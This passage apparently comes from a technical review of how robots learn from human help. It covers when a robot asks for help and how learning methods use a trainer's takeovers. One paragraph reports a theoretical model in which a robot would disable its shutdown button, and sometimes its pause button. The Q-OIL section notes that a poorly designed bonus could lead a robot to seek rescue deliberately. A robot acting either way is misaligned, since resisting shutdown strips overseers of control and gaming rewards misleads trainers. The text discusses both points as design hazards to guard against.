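Ordinary learning theory offers little guidance on when to wait for a human answer, because it assumes that the learner can make up for any mistake later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which a learner faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to know which is which. It may get stuck with low reward if it tries one, or miss the high reward if it avoids both. The solution is to ask a mentor, who shows the learner what they would do.

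In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examine how often a learner must ask for help. They define success as the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, as in the 37% calculation. They first prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks only rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

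Things improve if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and if advice carries over between similar situations. The second condition is

| (safety of the mentor's action here) − (safety of the mentor's action from a similar situation, used here) | ≤ L × distance between the two situations

where *L* is a constant. If the trainer has shown the robot how to pass a vase 40 centimetres away, the same action should be nearly as safe at 41 centimetres. The learner can then ask only when a situation is unlike anything it has asked about before. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that over a long enough time it asks in a shrinking share of situations, while the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls towards zero. The 2025 paper proves that such a learner can also do its job nearly as well as the mentor, without anyone ever resetting it to a safe starting point.

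These are theorems about the very long run. In the 2025 paper, the total shortfall against the mentor over *T* steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where *n* is how many numbers describe a situation. Halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when *n* is 1 and about four million times as many when *n* is 10. The robot tutor in Plymouth used 210 numbers. The learner also becomes only about as safe as its mentor, so a trainer who sometimes knocks over vases will teach the robot to do the same.

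### Asking twice

The trainer may also give the wrong order by mistake. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses a robot that tries to keep as many of people's possible goals within reach as it can, rather than guessing what they want. Such a robot has a reason to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, because the action takes away the person's chance to change their mind. It also has a reason to obey in the end, because otherwise the person would never get what they ordered.

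In their example, a person chooses between two actions and has a probability ε of making a mistake in each answer. The robot acts once it has heard the same choice *k* times in a row, and starts again if the answers differ. Each round of answering reduces the value of the result by 1%. When ε is 10%, the best *k* is 2, which is the original order plus one confirmation. Their formula gives this a score of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for obeying at once and slightly under 0.96 for waiting for a second confirmation.

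The best number of confirmations rises and then falls as people become less reliable. By the same formula, it is zero for someone who is wrong 1% of the time and two for someone who is wrong 30% of the time. At 49% it is zero again, because the person's second answer is hardly better than a coin toss.

In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot would usually leave its pause button working, but not if it expected people to press it too often or to need its help too badly while it was paused. In most cases it would also disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would permanently deprive people of its help. This result is theoretical and nobody has built such a robot, but it is another reason to put the stop button where the robot's own calculations can't affect it.

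### When waiting is dangerous

In all of these models, nothing changes while the person decides. Switching off has a value of exactly 0 in the Off-Switch Game, and refusing an unsafe instruction carries no penalty in CATWAY. A real robot may be holding a tray of glasses or standing on one leg when it asks its question, so waiting for an answer could itself cause an accident.

Suppose the choice is still the one worth 4 if the robot acts and 6.8 if it waits for a fallible answer, but the robot is now holding a heavy tray at arm's length, and every second of waiting adds an expected loss of 0.6 because the tray might slip. The advantage of waiting is

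2.8 − 0.6 × (seconds until the answer)

and it is gone after 4.7 seconds, hardly longer than Rosen's participants took to judge one arm movement in a headset. A trainer who has to come in from the next room will be far too late.

The robot can avoid this by putting the tray down first. If that costs 0.5, waiting is worth 6.3, and the trainer can take as long as they like. This is a *safe holding action*, something the robot does to make waiting harmless. It depends on what the robot is doing at the time:

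| Situation | Danger of simply stopping | Safe holding action |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a full tray | The tray slips as the wait goes on | Set it down on the nearest clear surface |
| Walking on two legs | The robot falls over | Finish the step and stand on both feet |
| Propping up a tipped vase | The vase falls if the arm loses power | Keep the motors on and hold still |

Cutting a waiting robot's power is therefore a poor default, because an arm can drop, as one did at the welding plant. If no answer comes, the robot should stay in its safe position.

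Pathak and Krishna mention that a robot holding an unstable object may need to reach a safe point before it asks, but their simulation doesn't include this step. They add that the robot must relate the answer to its state when it resumes. If the trainer says "yes, lift it higher" and the robot has meanwhile put the tray on the table, it has to pick the tray up again before it can act on the answer.

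In some situations, the robot has no safe action to take while it waits for an answer. If a glass is already sliding off the tray, the robot has to act at once, and asking only uses up the time it has. The designer can instead have the robot ask earlier, at the last moment when doing nothing is still harmless, which for the tray is before the robot lifts it.

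## Can the robot tell when it needs to ask?

Pathak and Krishna's rule for when a robot should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be right. They suggest measuring this by staging failures beforehand, but a robot in a home will also meet situations that nobody staged, where it has to estimate that likelihood itself. Researchers call a system *robot-gated* if the robot decides when to ask for help or hand over control, and *human-gated* if the person decides.

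With a robot-gated system, the trainer can do something else until the robot asks for help. But the robot may fail to ask and then do something bad (a *missed request*), or ask when it would have done the right thing anyway (a *needless request*).

### Confidence in one policy

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), the robot performs the action its policy has chosen only if the policy's confidence in that action is above a threshold. Otherwise the robot requests a demonstration, which the program adds to the training data. With a threshold of 80%, the cleaning robot goes left round the vase if it is 95% confident in that action, but asks if it is 55% confident in going left and 45% in going straight on. It also asks when a situation is too unlike anything in its data.

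In a driving simulation, the program needed fewer demonstrations if it chose when to ask for them than if the teacher chose. Chernova and Veloso also let the teacher correct mistakes afterwards, and combining the program's requests with the teacher's corrections worked best. So this early method still relied on a person to catch the mistakes the program made confidently.

### Disagreement among several policies

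A policy's confidence in an action can be badly wrong in a situation it wasn't trained on. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several neural networks on the same demonstrations and measures how much their proposed actions vary. The networks tend to agree in situations like those in the data and to differ more elsewhere, where they have had no examples to train them toward the same action.

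Suppose five networks steer the cleaning robot. In a familiar spot, they output left turns of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees, which have a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees. In an unfamiliar spot, they output turns of 30, 12 and 3 degrees to the left and 5 and 20 degrees to the right. The standard deviation is 16.7 degrees, and the average is 4 degrees to the left, a turn that none of the networks output.

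EnsembleDAgger lets the robot act only if it passes two tests. The *doubt rule* requires the variance of the proposals to be below a limit. The *discrepancy rule* requires the average proposal to be close to what the expert would do. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that the expert therefore has to supply an action at every time step. The expert's action is then ready whenever the robot fails a test, which avoids the delay of human decision-making, but the expert never gets a rest. A robot whose trainer is in the next room can still use the doubt rule, but to use the discrepancy rule it would have to predict what the trainer would do, as the earlier method SafeDAgger does.

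Menda and colleagues compared the two rules in simulation, with computer programs as the experts. In a pendulum-balancing task where both rules let the learner act in the same share of situations, the doubt rule kept it close to situations it knew. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered situations where it agreed with the expert only by chance, and these were often dangerous. When the task was teaching a simulated two-legged robot to run, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

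But familiar situations can also be dangerous. If the cleaning robot squeezes past the vase every day, the networks will have been trained on plenty of examples of the gap and their outputs will agree, even though an error of a few centimetres would knock the vase over. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work.

### Novelty, risk and a budget of help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added a test for these tight spots. Their examples include moving a fork close to someone's mouth. The program estimates

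risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q is the probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later success counting for somewhat less. It is the Q-value of a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The robot asks for help if either the networks' disagreement or the risk is above its limit.

The trainer chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as in 1% of time steps. The program then sets each limit so that 1% of the robot's past situations exceed it. With 10,000 past situations, the 100 most novel would exceed one limit and the 100 riskiest would exceed the other. Because either test can trigger a request, the robot can ask in nearly 2% of time steps. In one experiment, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of time steps and risk in 0.79%.

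This spares the designer a lot of tuning, but the budget doesn't depend on how dangerous the robot's surroundings are. The riskiest 1% of situations may all be harmless if the robot has worked only in an empty room, while many dangerous situations could fall outside the riskiest 1% if it works around vases.

Once the person has control, they keep it until the robot's proposals are close to their own actions and the risk is below its median for past situations. This stricter test prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

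In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues compared their method with SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and the human-gated HG-DAgger. LazyDAgger is similar to SafeDAgger but keeps the person in control for longer.

| Method | Successes alone after training | Successes with help available |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
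| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger (the person decides) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The last column is the best guide to missed requests. With LazyDAgger, the robot failed in nine of 20 runs even though a person was ready to help, so it probably asked too late, didn't ask, or took back control too soon. With ThriftyDAgger, it had no such failures in 20 runs, but that result is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

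ThriftyDAgger's lead in the middle column is harder to interpret. The person performed about 44 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and about 20 with HG-DAgger, so the robot may have learned more partly because it saw more demonstrations.

In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no other task. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. This is good evidence that robots should ask for help when one person has to supervise several of them. With a single robot and an attentive person, as in the table, help was just as effective when the person decided when to give it.

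### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to find a confidence threshold that gives a chosen success rate. Simply setting the threshold to 80% wouldn't guarantee that the robot is right 80% of the time. The program keeps every action that clears the threshold, and the robot asks for help if more than one is left.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner has recorded the right action for nine past instructions. The program had given those right actions confidences of 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45, 30 and 10%. The owner wants the right action to be in the set at least 80% of the time. With *N* past cases and an allowed error rate ε, the threshold is the *k*th highest of these confidences, where

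k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth highest confidence is 30%. The set for a new instruction therefore contains every action with at least 30% confidence.

| Instruction | Confidences | Set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the apple" | red apple 88%, toy apple 7% | red apple | Act |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | plastic bowl 55%, metal bowl 35% | both bowls | Ask |

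We can see why this works if we rank the new case together with the nine old ones by confidence in the right action. If the new case comes from the same mix of situations, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. When it is in the top eight, its right action meets the threshold, so the set contains the right action at least 80% of the time.

This argument holds even if the program's confidences are inaccurate. A poor program gives low confidence to many right actions, which lowers the threshold, enlarges the sets and leads to more questions. High reliability also requires enough past cases. With only nine cases, the formula for 95% reliability would need the tenth highest confidence, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to include every action. The owner would need at least 19 cases.

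*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that plan with a large language model. In its system, KnowNo, the model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, that none of them is right. The system then keeps or drops each option based on the model's confidence in it. If only one remains, the robot performs it. Otherwise the robot shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one or, if it isn't there, stops the robot. Ren and colleagues calibrated the system on 400 cases, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label.

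Small risks of error add up over a task with several steps, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks rather than single steps. They score each task by the lowest confidence the program gave to a correct action at any step. If 75% of these tasks score above the threshold, the robot should plan about 75% of new tasks correctly from start to finish.

KnowNo was tested on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and on a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen. The target success rates were 75% and 85%.

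| Test | Correct plans without help | Correct plans with KnowNo | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 41% | 76% | 92% |
| Kitchen | 62% | 87% | 67% |

The robots met their targets, but only by asking for help often. With a simpler rule, which added up the model's confidences without calibration, the robot needed even more help to plan equally well, and asked in 81% of kitchen trials. Ren and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, an older language model, without the real robot. It favoured options D and E regardless of their content. Its plans were still right 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

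### What the guarantee assumes

The 85% target is an average over many situations, so the robot could do better than that with apples and much worse with bowls and still meet it. The guarantee also allows confident mistakes. In the example with nine past cases, the program gave one right action a confidence of only 10%. If it gave a wrong action the other 90%, the set would contain only that action, and the robot would perform it without asking.

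The guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the action works. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. Ren and colleagues also assume that the language model has an accurate description of the objects and that the person gives the right answer.

Learning breaks the assumption that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. When the cleaning robot learns a new route, it meets situations that weren't in the calibration data. Retraining also changes its confidences, so a threshold calculated for last week's policy may be wrong for this week's. Even if the robot doesn't change, the trainer may want something different later. The designer could collect fresh cases after each update, but someone would have to label them.

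Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, recalibrate while the robot works. Their system, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each proposed movement, extending a distance *q* to either side, and asks for help when the interval is too wide. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the program updates *q*:

q ← q + (γ/p) × (miss − α)

Here *miss* is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The target miss rate is α, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and *p* is the probability of getting an expert action at that moment. Dividing by *p* gives more weight to rare feedback. If α is 0.1 and γ/p is 1 centimetre, a miss widens the interval by 0.9 centimetres on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.1. One miss for every nine hits leaves the interval unchanged, so over time about 10% of the expert's actions should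 fall outside it, even if the situations change.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that carried a cup to a place chosen by a simulated expert. After five rounds, the expert chose a different place. With ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of control rose at once from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, the expert's share stayed near 30%, although at the worst point the method's intervals missed all of the expert's actions. EnsembleDAgger's networks had all learned the old place from the same demonstrations, so their predictions could match and all be wrong. When the expert's goal stayed the same, the methods performed similarly.

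A real robot arm learned to wipe a whiteboard from 50 straight-line demonstrations. When the human expert switched to a zigzag, the arm asked for noticeably more help with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger, and after retraining it wiped in a clearer zigzag.

The guarantee holds only over a very long run, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and the first few misses could break something. The interval also stays the same when the expert supplies no action, so a robot that is too confident to ask finds out about a change only if somebody corrects it unprompted. To ensure some expert input, the software in the whiteboard test asked the expert for an action at random 20% of the time. A home robot could do the same at a lower rate, which would reveal some of its confident mistakes but also lead to some needless requests.

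### Asking once the robot is stuck

In reinforcement learning, the robot practises on its own, and a person may have to watch for hours in case it drops something it can't pick up. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes PAINT, a system that learns to recognize irreversible states, such as a mug on the floor beyond the arm's reach. A classifier estimates the probability that the robot can still return to where it started. When this falls below 50%, the robot asks for help.

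The person puts the mug back and labels some of the recorded situations as reversible or not. Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck until somebody helps, so the person only has to find when it got stuck. In a recording of 1,000 steps, they check step 500 first. If the robot wasn't stuck yet, they check step 750 next, and otherwise step 250. About ten checks are enough to label all 1,000 steps.

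PAINT also teaches the robot to avoid irreversible states, by giving it a lower reward in them than it could get anywhere else. Because the robot stays stuck, the program can calculate the Q-value of an action that leads there directly:

Q = (R − ε) / (1 − γ)

R is the lowest ordinary reward, ε is an extra penalty (not the error rate from conformal prediction), and γ is the weight of each reward relative to the one a step earlier. If R is 0, ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, the Q-value is −100.

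In two simulated tasks, the robot asked for help 80 times while moving a mug and 124 times while inserting a peg, or roughly once every 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues report up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods needed. The requests became rarer as training went on. The person had to supply about 1,000 labels for the mug task and 2,100 for the peg task.

These figures show how much PAINT reduces the need for a person to watch the robot, but not how much damage it prevents, because the robot asks for help only after the mistake, when the mug is already on the floor. If each of the 80 requests in the mug task meant a broken mug, teaching a household robot this way would be expensive. PAINT can also take random actions between asking for help and receiving it, to collect more examples of being stuck. This helped in a simulated maze, but it would be dangerous with a real arm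 next to broken crockery.

A robot with a good enough world model could apply the classifier to the situation it is about to create, and ask before letting go of the mug. But the classifier would first need examples of dropped mugs, perhaps from simulation. Xie and colleagues warn that when a new kind of irreversible state appears late in training, the classifier may mistake it for a reversible one, and the robot would then stay stuck without asking.

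### How many requests are missed or needless?

It is hard to know what would have happened if a robot hadn't asked for help, but results on real robots allow some rough estimates. In KnowNo's kitchen test, the robot's unaided plans were wrong in 38% of trials. Even if the robot asked in every one of those, it also asked in at least another 29% of trials, where its first choice was right. For sorting food, the same calculation gives at least 33%. Some of these requests were still reasonable, because the robot could only have been right by luck, as when the owner has two bowls and hasn't said which one they want.

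Plans still went wrong in 13% of kitchen trials and 24% of sorting trials. Missed requests for help caused at most that many failures, and probably fewer, because sometimes the robot asked but the right action wasn't among its options.

Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger on a surgical robot that threaded a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 runs when it could ask for help, so no missed request led to a failure. It asked about six times in those 15 runs, but would probably have failed in only about three of them without help. About half of the requests were therefore unnecessary, unless some runs needed help twice.

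Needless requests are hard to avoid because most of a competent robot's actions are good. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 proposals are bad. Suppose the robot asks about 80% of the bad proposals and only 5% of the good ones, and the trainer approves 5% of the bad ones they are asked about.

| Method | Bad actions performed | Responses from the trainer | When the trainer has to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
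| Explicit approval | 2 or 3 | 1,000 | At every proposal |
| Silent approval | about 7 | about 43 | At every proposal |
| Robot-gated requests | about 12 | about 88 | Only when the robot asks |

More than half of the 88 questions are needless. If practice reduces the robot's bad proposals from 50 to 5, it will ask about four bad actions and about 50 good ones, so more than nine in ten questions will be needless. A trainer who is used to saying yes could easily approve one of the four bad actions.

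In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) describe a program that asks for help only when it is likely to be useful. The program learns from records of how much earlier interventions helped a robot that had trouble navigating. They report fewer unnecessary alerts and better support for novices, with no loss of performance for experts.

### The robot that is wrong and confident

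Robot-gated control saves human attention, which matters most when one person supervises several robots. But the robot doesn't ask for help when it is confidently wrong. If the cleaning robot's training data contained no glass vases, all five of its networks may mistake one for empty floor and propose driving straight ahead. Adding networks wouldn't help, because they would all learn from the same data.

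In simulated driving, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found a mismatch between a program's uncertainty and the moments when people would step in. It also criticizes fixed thresholds, which don't adapt as the policy changes. It instead trains the robot to ask when a person would have intervened. The robot can then learn to ask about situations where its policy is confident but people usually object, although it may also learn to ignore dangers its trainer tends to overlook.

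*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model, separate from the policy, to estimate how far the task has progressed. The robot hands over control when those estimates suggest trouble. The system ran on four real tasks with large vision-language-action models. A policy that confidently closes its gripper on empty air makes no progress, so this method could catch a mistake that an ensemble would miss. But the progress estimate changes only after something has started to go wrong, which is early enough to retry a missed grasp but too late if a vase has already tipped over.

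In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot uses a world model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, but the human decides when to step in while the robot is collecting corrections.

Letting the robot decide when to ask is best suited to actions it can undo, where failing to ask means only a retry. Actions that could do permanent damage still need explicit approval. That requirement only covers dangers the designer has thought of, so the trainer also needs a way to take over without being asked.

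## What does the robot learn when the trainer takes over?

In a human-gated system, the trainer can take control at any time, without waiting for the robot to request help. A takeover can save the current attempt. It also leaves a recording of what the robot did before the trainer stepped in and what the trainer did instead. Learning programs use that recording in quite different ways.

A takeover usually goes like this:

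1. The robot acts on its current policy while the trainer watches.
2. The trainer moves an input device, which overrides the policy. For a robot arm this is often a SpaceMouse, a knob that the trainer pushes and twists to move the gripper.
3. The trainer steers the robot out of trouble and sometimes finishes the job.
4. The trainer lets go or presses a button, and the policy carries on from wherever the robot is now.
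5. The program adds the recording to its data and retrains the policy.

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the trainer has sole control from takeover until handback. In the original DAgger, control can switch at random between the learner and the expert at every time step. Kelly and colleagues argue that a driver feels this switching as lag in the steering and changes how they drive, so the robot learns from worse examples.

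### One takeover, three lessons

Suppose the cleaning robot is driving straight at the vase, and the trainer takes over when it is 10 centimetres away. HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy what the trainer did. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) penalizes the robot's last action before the takeover. HIL-SERL rewards only success at the task, and trains the robot on both the trainer's actions and its own.

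| Step | In control | What happens | HG-DAgger | RLIF reward | HIL-SERL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | Drives from 60 to 35 cm from the vase | Ignores it | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Robot | Drives from 35 to 10 cm from the vase | Ignores it | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Trainer | Turns sharply left | Copies it | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Trainer | Drives past the vase and hands back | Copies it | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Robot | Reaches the dirt | Ignores it | 0 | 1 |

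### HG-DAgger: copy the correction

HG-DAgger adds steps 3 and 4 to its demonstrations and retrains the policy to repeat those actions in the same situations. The robot learns to turn sharply left when it is 10 centimetres from a vase. It learns nothing from steps 1 and 2. Unless the original demonstrations show a better approach, it may drive up to the vase again and swerve at the last moment.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The trainer took over by turning a steering wheel and handed control back by pressing a button, while a separate safety driver sat ready. The policy was first trained on 10,000 demonstrated steps, with up to 2,000 more added in each of five rounds.

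Driving alone afterwards, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. A DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are too small to prove much, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

The timing of a takeover is also informative. The policy was an ensemble of networks, and the program recorded how much they disagreed each time the person took over. It averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in situations where it was below. Takeovers could therefore help designers set the limit at which a robot-gated system asks for help, which they otherwise have to guess.

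### RLIF: blame the action before the takeover

Spotting a mistake is often easier than fixing it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation.

RLIF therefore gives the action just before a takeover a reward of −1 and applies ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Driving on from 35 centimetres then has a Q-value of −1. Driving from 60 to 35 centimetres has a Q-value of 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, as long as the policy would still drive on from there. If the robot tries turning left at 35 centimetres and nobody takes over, that action has a Q-value of 0, so the robot learns to turn earlier than its trainer did.

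The reward does not depend on the dirt, so a robot that stayed in the doorway would get a perfect score unless the trainer also took over when the robot did nothing.

In simulation, RLIF learned well from experts who were bad at the task, as long as they took over at the right moments. One expert scored about 20% of the reference level at making a two-legged robot walk. The policy trained with RLIF reached 103%, while HG-DAgger's policy reached 12%. But this expert relied on a separate judge to decide when to step in, and that judge could be much better than the expert's own walking. When the expert stepped in at random instead, RLIF reached 19%.

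A human operator also trained a real robot arm with RLIF. After 20 minutes of training, including resets, the arm succeeded every time at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

A late takeover can penalize the wrong action, just as a late "bad" can. If the robot has already begun to swerve away from the vase when the trainer takes over, the swerve gets the full −1, and reinforcement learning spreads only some of that penalty back to earlier actions.

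### HIL-SERL: learn from both sets of actions

Most newer methods try to beat HIL-SERL, the system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience, an arrangement that Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) adopt and describe explicitly in *HiL-ResRL*. One store starts with demonstrations and gains every step that the trainer controls. The other holds everything from live training, including the trainer's steps. Each update draws half its examples from each store. If the first holds 1,000 steps and the second 10,000, a step from a takeover is drawn 11 times as often as one of the robot's own.

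The robot earns 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, so credit flows back from the dirt. Once the policy has learned the trainer's turn, the five steps have these Q-values:

| Step | Q-value |
|---|---|
| 1. Robot drives forward | 0.66 |
| 2. Robot drives at the vase | 0.73 |
| 3. Trainer turns left | 0.81 |
| 4. Trainer passes the vase | 0.90 |
| 5. Robot reaches the dirt | 1.00 |

Driving at the vase gets 0.73 because the trainer rescued the attempt. Turning left at 35 centimetres would save a step and be worth 0.81, so the robot can still find the better route if it tries it. But neither value reflects the danger to the vase. The trainer prevented the collision, so the data doesn't include one, and driving at the vase scores lower only because it takes an extra step.

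Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, also object that HIL-SERL gives credit to the actions that made a takeover necessary. Their program, PACT, estimates progress on the task to find the stretch before the takeover where progress fell. If PACT still rates the robot's choice at the takeover above the trainer's, it lowers the values of the actions in that stretch. They compared it with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, starting each from 20 demonstrations. The intervention rate is the share of steps that the trainer controlled during training.

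| Task | Success: HIL-SERL / PACT | Intervention rate: HIL-SERL / PACT | Minutes of training: HIL-SERL / PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing | 85% / 95% | 44% / 19% | 23 / 21 |
| Inserting | 73% / 90% | 45% / 33% | 52 / 30 |
| Picking up | 67% / 95% | 36% / 26% | 75 / 47 |
| Picking up and placing | 55% / 70% | 55% / 37% | 111 / 95 |
| Assembling | 10% / 62.5% | 56% / 47% | 143 / 122 |
| Average | 58% / 82.5% | 47% / 32% | 81 / 63 |

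With HIL-SERL, a person steered the robot nearly half the time, and even with PACT about a third of the time. This kind of training therefore takes up most of the trainer's attention, and a trainer at home would need a lot of patience.

HIL-SERL may also look worse in these comparisons than it is, because researchers with competing methods ran them and chose when to stop training. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) trained HIL-SERL for about five hours on a task with a USB plug, and it reached 100%. Their own method reached 99% in 30 minutes. However, this difference comes from a single real task, and Wang and Wang have not yet reported tests showing which part of their method is responsible.

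### Adding approval to the correction

The trainer can also judge the steps they didn't control. In CEILing, from *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a trainer gives both corrections and evaluative feedback. Combining the two worked best, and the robot learned complex tasks from camera images in under an hour of real-world training. In the vase example, the trainer could rate steps 1 and 2 "bad" and step 5 "good", so the robot would also learn from the steps that HG-DAgger ignores.

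*π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) leaves most of this judging to software. RECAP, its training method for large vision-language-action models, uses a second network to estimate how well the task is going. The program uses this estimate to label each action as having high or low advantage, and the policy trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot goes to work, the program gives the policy the "high" label so that it produces actions of that kind. The robot can therefore learn from its own successes and failures as well as from corrections. The drive at the vase could stay in the data as an example of a poor action, which HG-DAgger cannot use.

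OHP-RL treats a takeover as a choice between two actions. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, record what the trainer did and what the robot was about to do at the same moment. The program pulls the policy towards the first and pushes it away from the second, much as Jiang and colleagues' headset system does with rejected plans. The strength of the pull depends on the situation, and the program trains it towards

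β = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q(trainer's action) − Q(robot's current choice)))

If the trainer's left turn is worth 0.81 and the robot would still drive into the vase, which is worth 0, then β is 0.69. Once the robot proposes an equally good turn, β drops to 0.5. In situations where nobody took over, the program trains β towards 0, so the robot is free to choose its own actions. The robot also gets the usual reward for finishing the task.

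Mo and colleagues trained a real arm on three tasks and then let it work alone:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 68% |

On the bell task, the robot had to approach the bell from above, because a sideways approach could tip it over. With the preference signal, the robot kept to this approach, as its trainer had insisted, whereas without the signal the policy went for quick contact and often moved sideways near the bell. A success rate, such as HIL-SERL's 98%, may not reflect this sort of difference.

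### When people take over, and how well they correct

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight people with experience steering robots remotely supervised a simulated arm as it trained on three tasks with HIL-SERL. The researchers scored the actions using Q-values from a near-ideal policy they trained for each task.

The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, but in the period before, the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had moved away from it. A rule based on this lack of progress predicted 61% of takeovers in new data, compared with 45% for a rule based on how bad the latest action was. But only about one in six of the progress rule's predictions was correct, so people's timing remains hard to predict.

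The study's procedure may have encouraged participants to take over when progress stalled. According to the paper, they stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and they may have been instructed to do so.

Participants' corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where a coin toss would give 50%. Reaching the goal would take 3.2 times as long after the average correcting action as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal.

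This is a problem for HG-DAgger, which treats every correction as right. Between 30 and 48% of the actions it copied would be no better than what the robot was about to do. The trainer may also prefer a different solution from the robot's. If the robot has learned to pass the vase on the right and the trainer keeps steering it left, a policy that averages the two will steer it straight into the vase. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's final policy often chose different actions from the trainer's, although both usually succeeded.

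RLIF handles clumsy corrections better, but it penalizes the last action before the takeover, which was often no worse than the earlier ones. This penalty does help with the robot that stays in the doorway, since people would take over from it when it did nothing.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the value of whatever the trainer did, so that the robot tries it. The effect fades as takeovers become rarer. Q-OIL leaves the bonus out when it calculates the values of earlier steps, so driving at the vase stays at 0.73, below the 0.81 for turning early. If a bonus of 0.5 spread back like an ordinary reward, the left turn would be worth 1.76 and driving at the vase 0.9 × 1.76 = 1.58, so the robot would learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued.

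Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods, including two versions of Q-OIL. Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger learned something, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. RLIF got a perfect score on the real peg, however, so a method's ranking may depend heavily on the task, the training time allowed and the trainer.

Q-OIL also improved a real two-armed robot that already had a trained policy. After 17 takeovers, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% after 36 takeovers with the strongest competing method.

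### Do trainers step in before danger?

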